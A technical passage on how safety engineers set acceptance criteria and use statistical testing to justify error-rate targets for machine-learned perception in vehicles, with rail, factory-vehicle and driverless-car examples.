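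A reference system is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. It must have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work in similar conditions. According to ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, service history alone is unlikely to prove a high-integrity system safe, because such systems have to fail so rarely. The regulator also expects the new system to match the old one's engineering, including its redundancy and quality processes.

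Explicit risk estimation means working out how often a hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be, then comparing the result with a criterion. The European regulation has included numerical targets for failures of electronic and programmable systems since a 2015 amendment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further as long as the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

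Besides meeting the numerical target, the proposer must control systematic failures, which include many perception errors, using safety and quality processes of matching rigour from recognised standards. The numerical route therefore still depends on standards for the kind of failure that matters most in learned perception, and the standards for machine learning are new.

The obstacle detector would probably need explicit estimation anyway. A proposer may borrow a code of practice from another sector if the assessor accepts it, but ISO/PAS 8800, the obvious candidate, offers no specific method for deriving an acceptable miss rate. A reference system would have to be a similar detector with a long record on similar lines. ORR's condition for explicit estimation is that minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. The York derivation for lane keeping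 would have difficulty meeting this condition, because just capping the probabilities at 1 raised its tolerable error rate about ninefold.

This method still produces safety requirements, which are the measures the proposer selects to control the risk. The process ends only when the proposer has shown that the system meets all of them. If the argument for a car depends on its driving at no more than 30 km/h near crossings, engineers can trace and test that limit just as they did SW-12. The risk argument adds a reason why 30 km/h is low enough.

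The method predates the current interest in AI. In *Impact of ROGS*, a review of the British rail safety regulations, the regulator ORR planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how the existing duties apply to AI.

### What each criterion asks for

An explicit estimate of the remaining risk is of little use without a rule for judging it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four rationales that ISO 21448 suggests for setting such a rule. All four serve a more general criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk.

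| Criterion | The risk is acceptable if | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | A list of possible further measures, with the cost and benefit of each |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | Population death rates and an estimate of the added risk |
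| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | The new system is at least as safe as comparable ones in use | Safety records or acceptance criteria of those systems |
| Positive risk balance | Automated vehicles cause less harm on average than human drivers | Crash statistics for human drivers and an estimate for the automated vehicle |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Society would not judge the risk unacceptable in that context | An argument that usually rests on one or more of the other criteria |

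Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers therefore cannot decide by themselves which risks are acceptable, and the definition gives them nothing to measure. European and UN approval rules are somewhat more definite, since they compare the automated vehicle with a manual one driven competently and carefully.

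ALARP has the longest legal history of the five. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine owner's duties. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. It would be disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

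Under ALARP, a company may have to adopt a safety measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The greater the initial risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be before the company can refuse. Inspectors usually avoid this calculation by comparing the company's precautions with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new for that comparison, the company follows whatever good practice exists and then considers what else it could do.

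For a pedestrian detector, the list of further measures might include a second type of sensor, a lower speed at night and 50,000 more night-time training images. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits are much harder, particularly for the images, because nobody knows how much risk the images would remove until the developers have collected them, retrained the network and tested it again.

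The comparative criteria require a comparator, and GAMAB often lacks one because developers often use learned perception for jobs that no earlier machine could do. For positive risk balance, developers can compare the system with human drivers, but Koopman and Widen note that a fair baseline is difficult to establish. National crash statistics, for instance, cover old cars, icy roads and drunk drivers, while a new automated vehicle may drive only in one city in good weather.

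Even a simple comparison involves several choices. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the system brakes for an obstacle that is not there and another car runs into the back. The risk counts as acceptable if the system brakes without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

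B = M / A

where M is the total distance that vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. If the cars in some country drove 600 billion kilometres a year and had 200,000 such collisions, B would be 3 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 would then allow one false braking in 6 million kilometres.

The benchmark is strict in that most false braking does not cause a collision, but lenient in that it is implicitly set as if the system prevented every rear-end collision, which no such system can do. The standard also allows a correction for collisions in the statistics that followed justified braking by a human driver, and developers may have to estimate this correction by simulation. The data only partly determine the result, although it looks like a fact about traffic.

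A developer may also face several criteria at once. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that these can be in different units, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year, or simply a positive balance, which makes them hard to compare with a particular system's residual risk.

### A safety case with two claims

Kläs and colleagues (2021) suggest that a safety case for a learned component should make two separate claims. The target claim is that the component's rate of dangerous errors is below a numerical limit, with a stated level of confidence. The ALARP claim is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Many safety cases mix such criteria or leave them implicit. Kläs and colleagues think this is one reason readers struggle to see how a low-level test result supports the conclusion.

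The ALARP claim is not enough by itself because a system may still be dangerous when nobody can practicably make it safer. Kläs and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a state-of-the-art algorithm might misread one stop sign in 200. A car that relied on it and met 20 stop signs a day would misread one about every ten days. Its developers might truthfully claim that they had used the best network and data available and that no reasonable expense would improve it, but the car would still regularly drive through junctions where it should have stopped.

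British practice guards against this by pairing ALARP with an upper limit above which a risk is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A company that cannot get the risk below the limit should not run the system. Without the limit, ALARP is open to Koopman and Widen's complaint that, for immature technology, it may be too rigorous, too lax, or both. It can require measures beyond what makes a risk reasonable, and it can also allow a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

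Under the target claim, a developer whose detector just meets its limit could leave out a cheap change to the training data that would halve its errors. The target also stays fixed while the technology improves, so a figure that was ambitious in 2021 may be easy to reach a few years later. The target may also be wrong, since it comes from uncertain estimates of exposure and harm. The ALARP claim provides some protection against errors in those estimates, because developers have to keep reducing the risk past the target while it remains practicable.

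Each claim draws on different stages of the work.

| Stage | Evidence for the target claim | Evidence for the ALARP claim |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines the target and the conditions in which it applies | Sets out what later stages have to achieve |
| Construction | None | Developers tried better designs and data until the gains levelled off |
| Analysis | None | Developers looked for weaknesses and used the findings to improve the model |
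| Testing | Error rate on fresh, representative data, with a confidence level | None |
| Operation | Checks that real conditions still match those of the tests | Developers collect difficult cases and use them to improve the model |

Keeping construction and analysis out of the target claim prevents the common mistake of judging a model on the data used to choose it. Developers measure the error rate many times while improving a model and choose the best-scoring version each time, so the final score on those data is too favourable. The target claim needs images that played no part in any of those choices. If the developers use a failed final test to repair the network, they need new test data before they can make the claim again.

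For the ALARP claim, Kläs and colleagues suggest that developers track how much each activity still improves the model and stop when it yields little for reasonable effort. They do not propose fixed thresholds for each activity, since nobody can say how many network designs a developer ought to try. A developer searching at random for better training settings, for example, would stop after no longer finding any. This approach is practical, but it shows only that one activity has stopped producing much improvement. Another network design or an extra sensor might still bring a large improvement, so an assessor needs to know which alternatives the developers considered as well as when they stopped.

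Kläs and colleagues concede that critics could attack both claims. Engineers do not yet know enough about which measures work for machine learning to be sure they have chosen the best combination, and they have little practical experience with numerical targets for learned components. Kläs and colleagues propose collecting data in operation and revising the argument accordingly, which helps later versions more than it helps the people who share the road or factory floor with the first one.

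### A target for a driverless factory vehicle

Kläs and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a driverless vehicle that carries material around a factory. Conventional driverless vehicles do not rely on AI for their safety, but they can interpret little of their surroundings, which limits their use. A human forklift driver, by contrast, can proceed without stopping when a worker makes eye contact and waves the forklift on. To do the same, a driverless vehicle needs a learned component that detects whether a person has noticed the vehicle and is giving way. The hazardous misperception is to classify someone as giving way when they are not.

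Their requirement is that this must happen in no more than one of N cases, and they leave N open. The following figures are invented to show how one could derive it. Suppose that a factory tolerates 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per operating hour from this error, that a vehicle meets 20 people per hour, and that one error in 100 leads to a serious injury. If p is the probability of an error in one encounter, then

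20 × p × 0.01 ≤ 10⁻⁶, which gives p ≤ 5×10⁻⁶

The target allows the component to make this error in at most one encounter in 200,000. At that rate, a vehicle would make the error once in 10,000 hours and seriously injure someone once in a million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would cause one serious injury every two years on average. To show with 95% confidence that the component meets the target, testers would need about 600,000 independent, representative encounters without this error.

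The derivation counts encounters instead of camera frames. An encounter may last for hundreds of frames, but if the component misjudges the person in all of them, that counts as one error. This avoids a problem that undermined the lane-keeping example, because the derivation needs no assumption about how errors in successive frames are related.

The number of encounters is the only input that is easy to measure, and even that varies from site to site. The tolerable injury rate is a value judgement. A company could try to support it with the injury record of human forklift drivers, but someone would still have to decide whether to compare the vehicle with an average driver or a careful one, and how much safer it should be. They would also have to decide how much of the total tolerable risk to allot to this error, because the vehicle could injure people in other ways.

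The 1% figure is partly an estimate and partly a guess. It depends on the vehicle's speed and braking, and on whether people move out of the way in time. Measuring it directly would endanger workers, so engineers would have to rely on simulation, near misses and accident reports from similar machines. The figure could also change after the vehicle enters service, because workers who have repeatedly seen the vehicle stop for them may stop watching it, and then a larger share of errors would end in injury.

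| Change to the example | Highest tolerable error rate per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| A busier site, with 100 encounters per hour | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| An error injures someone in 10% of cases | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| This error may use only a tenth of the tolerable injury rate | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| All three changes together | 1×10⁻⁸ |

Each of these changes is plausible, and together they make the target 500 times stricter. An error of 10% in one input changes the formula's result by only about 10%, but an input such as the share of errors that injure someone could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

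The limit also depends on which encounters are counted. The component can wrongly detect that someone is giving way only when that person is not. If half the people the vehicle meets do give way, only 10 of the 20 encounters per hour carry this risk, and the limit for each of those is 10⁻⁵. Applying that limit to all 20 would permit twice the intended number of errors.

Meeting the target would not complete the safety case. Suppose the vehicle could slow to walking pace whenever its detection of a person was uncertain, which would add a few seconds to each delivery. Under the ALARP claim, the company would have to add this measure unless the delay were grossly disproportionate to the injuries the measure prevented.

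### Harm to particular groups

A limit on the average error rate does not restrict who suffers the errors. Suppose the factory has 200 workers who meet the vehicle equally often, and one of them has a habit of raising a hand while talking. If the component made errors only with that worker, it could still meet the overall target of 5×10⁻⁶ while misjudging them in one encounter in 1,000, which would expose them to 200 times the average risk.

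Koopman and Widen object to net risk as the measure of safety partly for this reason. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a region with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, the new total would be 50, including 40 pedestrians. The risk balance is positive, since 50 fewer people die. But pedestrians, who may never use an automated vehicle, would face more risk while the people inside one became safer.

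Their other main objection concerns breaking the law. A car might roll slowly through stop signs whenever it judges the junction clear, and a study might show that this reduces net harm by preventing rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen think society would still regard the risk as unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a traffic offence. The statistics on rear-end collisions would be a poor defence if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

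They propose to redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, drawing on incidents with robotaxis on American streets. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets every constraint. Low net risk would normally be one constraint, alongside limits on particular patterns of harm. They also widen the definition of risk to include patterns of loss and how much these matter to the people affected, and they count negative effects on society as losses.

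Some of these constraints are ordinary rules of behaviour. One of their examples is that a vehicle should leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software estimates that a collision is unlikely. Such a rule has a practical advantage over a pure risk argument because engineers can trace it to a design decision and test it on a road. However, the vehicle still has to recognise the fire engine, so engineers still face the difficulty of specifying perception.

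Nolte and colleagues reply that the existing vocabulary is already broad enough. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and objectives need not be limited to avoiding injuries. They would extend the concept of harm to cover violations of people's values, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or legality, and they argue that the new definition of loss mainly moves the complexity elsewhere. The disagreement is largely about words, since both sides want safety to cover more than the number of injuries. But Koopman and Widen have a practical reason for changing the words. Companies have an incentive to read a standard in whichever way makes compliance cheapest, and a standard that merely allows a broad reading does not oblige them to adopt it.

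More seriously, constraints need thresholds too. To apply "Automated vehicles must not shift risk onto pedestrians", somebody has to decide how large an increase in risk counts, over what period and with what confidence, because no vehicle with a fallible detector can guarantee that it will never hit a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen implicitly accept this, since their examples of constraints include a positive risk balance, the absence of unreasonable risk and limits on individual risks. Their proposal therefore keeps the acceptance criteria but applies several at once, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

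A constraint can be absolute when it concerns what the developers intend. For example, they can refuse to program rolling stops, and an assessor can check this. But because they cannot guarantee that the car will never overlook a stop sign, they need a rate for that error and a limit on it, and the reasoning that led to 5×10⁻⁶ applies again.

Separate limits also require more evidence. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people a vehicle meets, a test that samples encounters at random must be 100 times as large to demonstrate the same error rate for them as for people in general. Developers can make the test smaller by deliberately collecting more examples of a group, but only if somebody has thought to name that group, and they probably would not have thought of the worker with the raised hand.

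### Choosing a convenient criterion

Direct risk arguments give developers considerable freedom, some of which they could abuse. UL 4600, for example, defines a system as safe if its risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives latitude to the people who write the safety case, because they define what "safe" means. Kläs and colleagues mention that comparing a system with human performance can yield less demanding targets than minimum endogenous mortality, and they present this as an opportunity for AI. A sceptic could see it as a warning, because a developer who fails one criterion can look for another.

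Developers can choose the inputs, as well as the criterion, to get the result they want. Suppose the factory vehicle's developers test their component and find an error rate of 2×10⁻⁵, four times the limit. They could retrain it, or they could reconsider how often an error leads to injury. If they lowered their estimate from 1% to 0.25%, the limit would rise to exactly 2×10⁻⁵ and the component would pass. The lower estimate might be correct, but an assessor should trust it much less than if the developers had written it down before the test.

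Railway law lets the proposer choose which principle to apply and forbids the assessor to impose one. The proposer still has to show that it has applied the principle adequately and consistently, the criteria for explicit estimation have to come from legislation or notified national rules, and an independent body reviews both the process and the result. Under the US military's system safety standard, which Koopman and Widen also examine, a designated authority has to accept the remaining risk, so it is at least clear who made the decision.

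Conventional assurance has a similar problem. The van's engineers also chose their requirements, and an assessor who only followed the links would have missed their mistake about the brake pedal. In the factory example, the 1% is an explicit premise that an assessor can challenge. Challenging it takes more expertise than checking compliance with a standard, and Kläs and colleagues point out that a certification body that accepts such an argument can no longer disclaim responsibility for the system's safety.

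## What statistical theory says testing can prove

The developers of the factory vehicle have to show that it misclassifies a person as giving way in at most one encounter in 200,000. Even if they record 600,000 encounters without such an error, they cannot be certain of meeting the target, because a component with an error rate slightly above it could pass the same test by luck. Statistical theory gives the probability of passing by luck, and therefore the number of trials needed to support a claim.

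### Three divided by the number of trials

Let p be the probability of an error in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the component gets through n of them without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, testers choose a small probability, usually 5%, and solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

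p ≈ 3/n

If a component passes n trials without an error, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A component with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

With 600,000 encounters, the bound equals the target of 5×10⁻⁶. A vehicle that meets 20 people an hour would need 30,000 hours to collect that many encounters, while ten such vehicles would need 3,000 hours each.

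The rule works the same way for hours or kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues give the general form used in ISO 21448, −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is not good enough. If an emergency-braking system is allowed to brake without cause once in 6 million kilometres, testers must drive about 18 million kilometres without a single false braking.

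For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3×10⁹ hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same figure of 3×10⁹ hours from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems.

Developers can shorten a test by counting something more frequent than harm. If the factory tested its limit of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour directly, it would need three million hours without an injury. Counting errors takes only 30,000 hours, but this hundredfold reduction depends entirely on the assumption that one error in 100 injures somebody. If the developers also estimate that fraction from data, they have to split the allowed 5% uncertainty between the two estimates, for example by demonstrating each with 97.5%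 confidence to get 95% overall. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing field testing, including this one, and found none that could fully replace it.

### When the test finds an error

A single error in 600,000 encounters does not prove that the component misses its target, but it raises the bound. Testers now have to ask which error rate would give a 5% chance of at most one error. For rare errors, the number expected in the whole test is λ = np, and the condition becomes

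e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is λ ≈ 4.74, so the bound rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. After 600,000 encounters with one error, the developers can claim only that the error rate is below 7.9×10⁻⁶ per encounter.

| Errors allowed in the test | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Encounters needed to show 5×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 600,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 950,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1.55 million |
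| 10 | 16.96/n | 3.4 million |

The shortest test is the one a good component is most likely to fail. A component ten times better than required would still fail about 26% of the time by making at least one error in 600,000 encounters. If the developers plan for 1.55 million encounters and allow up to three errors, the same component passes more than 99% of the time.

Testers have to choose the number of permitted errors before they start. Suppose they plan for 600,000 encounters without an error, find one, and decide to continue to 950,000, hoping to find no more. A component exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing the extended one, so the real confidence is about 92%. Further extensions would lower it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore do not permit an extension under the fixed test they describe. Other statistical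 designs allow repeated looks at the data if testers plan them in advance.

### Why 10⁻⁹ is out of reach

Two papers published in 1993 showed that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates required of critical aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

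Butler and Finelli then ask whether testers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the failure rates of successive versions. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the last of these faults would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

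Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that receives one input a month in 16 days. Testing a flight-control system that takes ten inputs per second would still take more than a million years. Testers also have to decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it. For a pedestrian detector, someone usually has to label the images.

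*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that debugging has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analyse failures recorded while engineers tested and repaired a military-style command and control system. Both columns of times below use the same units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Ratio |
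|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the engineers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them brings a smaller improvement. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

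The table also assumes that every repair works. A faulty repair could make the program much worse, and the engineers would need another long run without failures to rule this out. Developers face the same problem each time they retrain a neural network.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that every value of λ seemed equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this distribution gives

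P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000.

If the factory's test runs for 30,000 hours without the error, there are even odds that the error will occur within the next 30,000 hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year would reach that total in about three weeks. The developers would have met their target but should expect the error soon after the fleet starts work. Whether that is acceptable depends on the estimate that only one error in 100 leads to a serious injury.

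Better mathematics cannot remove the limit, because a short test provides too little information. Suppose one system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and another at 10⁻⁶. The first has a 99.9999% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the second has a 99.9% chance. A clean run of 1,000 hours is almost equally likely for both, so it cannot show which one was tested. A model can pick one only by relying on an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims a typical life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must have believed in that figure before the test began.

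Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a lower limit on the failure probability that can be demonstrated, although readers have often taken their work to mean that nobody can demonstrate one below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. What testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, and cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. As tests get longer, doubts about the simulator and the method of recognising wrong outputs become more important than the number of trials. Where the requirement still cannot be demonstrated, Littlewood and Strigini want people to decide openly whether to accept the risk, without claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

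### Miles for driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

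Real driverless cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and comparing them with human drivers then requires much more driving. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected. It takes so many miles because deaths are rare and the two death rates are similar.

The calculation greatly influenced the debate, but its assumption of a small test fleet is out of date. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) put the distance driven autonomously by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, at more than 20 million miles, and fleets have since accumulated far more. Developers can also compare less serious crashes, which are more common and so require fewer miles. But crash records reflect the performance of the whole vehicle, including its speed limits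 and backup systems, so they provide little evidence of how often the perception component is wrong.

### Arguing that there are no faults

Much of conventional software assurance does not try to estimate a failure rate. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes two approaches. The "statistical" approach infers the failure rate from realistic testing, while the "perfectionist" approach uses reviews, proofs and careful development to argue that the software has no dangerous faults. Nobody can be certain that such faults are absent, so the perfectionist claim should also be stated as a probability.

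The two approaches meet in a single formula. Let q be the probability that the program is perfect, and let ϑ be its probability of failure per use if it is not. The chance of getting through T uses without a failure is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − ϑ)ᵀ

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the first does not change. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in all. Even if the system failed only once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in them would be 5%. If engineers could justify a 90% probability of perfection, that chance would be at least 90%, however many trips the cars made. Rushby's account of DO-178B relies on this reasoning.

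Bertolino and Strigini think that a high probability of perfection is plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow, proven claim. The van's interlock might qualify. They still recommend realistic tests, because imperfect software can be very likely to fail. The first delivered version of the Space Shuttle's software had a fault with a more than 1% chance of stopping its computers from synchronising at start-up. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

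The perfectionist approach can almost never be used for learned perception. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because "the failures are too easy to find". A developer whose detector has missed some pedestrians in testing knows it is imperfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise assumes that autonomous vehicle software will have faults.

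A developer could claim perfection in a narrower sense, that the detector never makes an error that lasts long enough to cause harm. Bertolino and Strigini's formula would apply, since they allow "failure" to mean only a dangerous failure. But the developer would need evidence that the claim holds for every possible image sequence, and without a definition of a pedestrian there is no specification to prove the network against. Claiming perfection is more promising for the simple parts around the network, such as a guard that limits the vehicle's speed. For the network itself, developers have to rely on failure rates.

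### Combining tests with earlier beliefs

Bayesian statistics uses what the developers knew before the test, which the 3/n rule leaves out. An assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems (the prior distribution), then updates this with the test results to get the posterior distribution. From this, the assessor can state a belief directly, such as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. The 95% in the 3/n rule instead means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

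Nobody can honestly specify a probability for every possible failure rate, so assessors often choose a convenient prior distribution. But when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic result.

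Suppose the factory's developers designed their component for an error rate of 5×10⁻⁷, ten times better than required, and are 90% confident that they achieved it. They have no view about how the remaining 10% is distributed. Call the design goal ε, the confidence in it θ, and the required limit p. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts all the probability on two points:

- The 90% goes on a rate of exactly ε. This is the highest rate that still meets the goal, and therefore the one that a clean test supports least.
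- The other 10% goes just above p. A component there is too error-prone, but harder to expose than one with a much higher rate.

After n encounters without an error, the probability that the component meets its limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For n = 166,000, the chance of a clean record is about 0.92 at the design goal and 0.44 at the limit. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%. The developers need just over a quarter of the encounters that the 3/n rule requires.

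| Prior confidence in the design goal | Encounters without an error needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 166,000 |
| 50% | 654,000 |
| 10% | 1.14 million |

A developer whose prior confidence that the system meets the goal is less than about 56% would need more encounters than the 3/n rule requires. A developer who is already 95% confident would need no test, which shows how much of the conclusion can come from the prior. No amount of testing can support a claim below 5×10⁻⁷, because the stated beliefs include no information about rates below the goal.

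Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for RAND's example. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% confidence, it takes 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites the approach as a way to reduce testing to a feasible amount for developers who already have strong grounds for confidence.

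If one death occurs during testing, the 4.74/n rule requires 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Under the worst prior for this case, if the car met its goal, it did so by an enormous margin. A death would then have been almost impossible, so its occurrence is strong evidence against the car having met its goal.

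The method is also easy to misuse because the worst prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of a year without failures, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for the second kind of question, the chance of handling a given number of future demands without failure.

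The hardest part is justifying the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, and from the record of similar systems. Such a record would have to be long. According to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify the factory's 90%. But a success here means a component with an error rate below 5×10⁻⁷, which takes about 6 million encounters to demonstrate by the 3/n rule. A developer with eight such components would already have done far more testing than the method saves.

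### What the calculations assume

All these results assume that the test is a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure, drawn from the conditions of real use. They also assume that the software stays the same and that testers recognise every failure. The factory's 600,000 encounters could violate any of these assumptions.

The trials have to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose 10% of encounters happen at night, when the component errs once in 1,000 encounters, but the developers test only by day. Even if the daytime tests showed no errors, the overall error rate would be at least 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the limit. More daytime tests would tighten the bound without revealing the night-time errors. Image data sets commonly do not follow the operational profile, because developers select pictures for variety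 or convenience rather than sampling them at random from use.

If trials are not independent, a test provides less information than its size suggests. Suppose the developers count 600,000 camera frames instead of encounters, and each encounter lasts 200 frames. They have observed only 3,000 encounters, so the bound on the error rate per encounter is 10⁻³, which is 200 times too high. Separate encounters can also be related. If all 600,000 encounters involve the same 200 workers, the test provides much evidence about those workers but little about people in other factories. By the 3/n rule with n = 200, up to 1.5% of people elsewhere could have a habit that the component always misreads.

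Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can greatly change conservative Bayesian results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that failures in a row require more testing afterwards than the same number of separate failures.

The results apply only to the version tested. If the developers find an error after 400,000 encounters and retrain the network, they cannot count those encounters towards the new version unless they can justify a belief about how the two versions compare. Zhao and colleagues calculate how the strength of that belief affects the mileage required. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its makers then update the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million further miles. At 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version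 needed. The old version needed less because the assessor was 90% sure that it met its design goal, whereas for the new one the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to another city.

Finally, testers have to notice the failures. If the people who review the factory's recordings catch only half of the errors, finding none supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If they never recognise one type of error, the test places no limit on how often it occurs. The factory's reviewers have to judge whether each worker was giving way, which the worker may not have made clear.

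Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe another problem in assessing a monitor that can override a car's planned path. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, so the answer depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad also show that a failure log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Their calculations assume each event is labelled correctly, so doubt about the labels would add to the uncertainty.

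### The charge that statistics are misused

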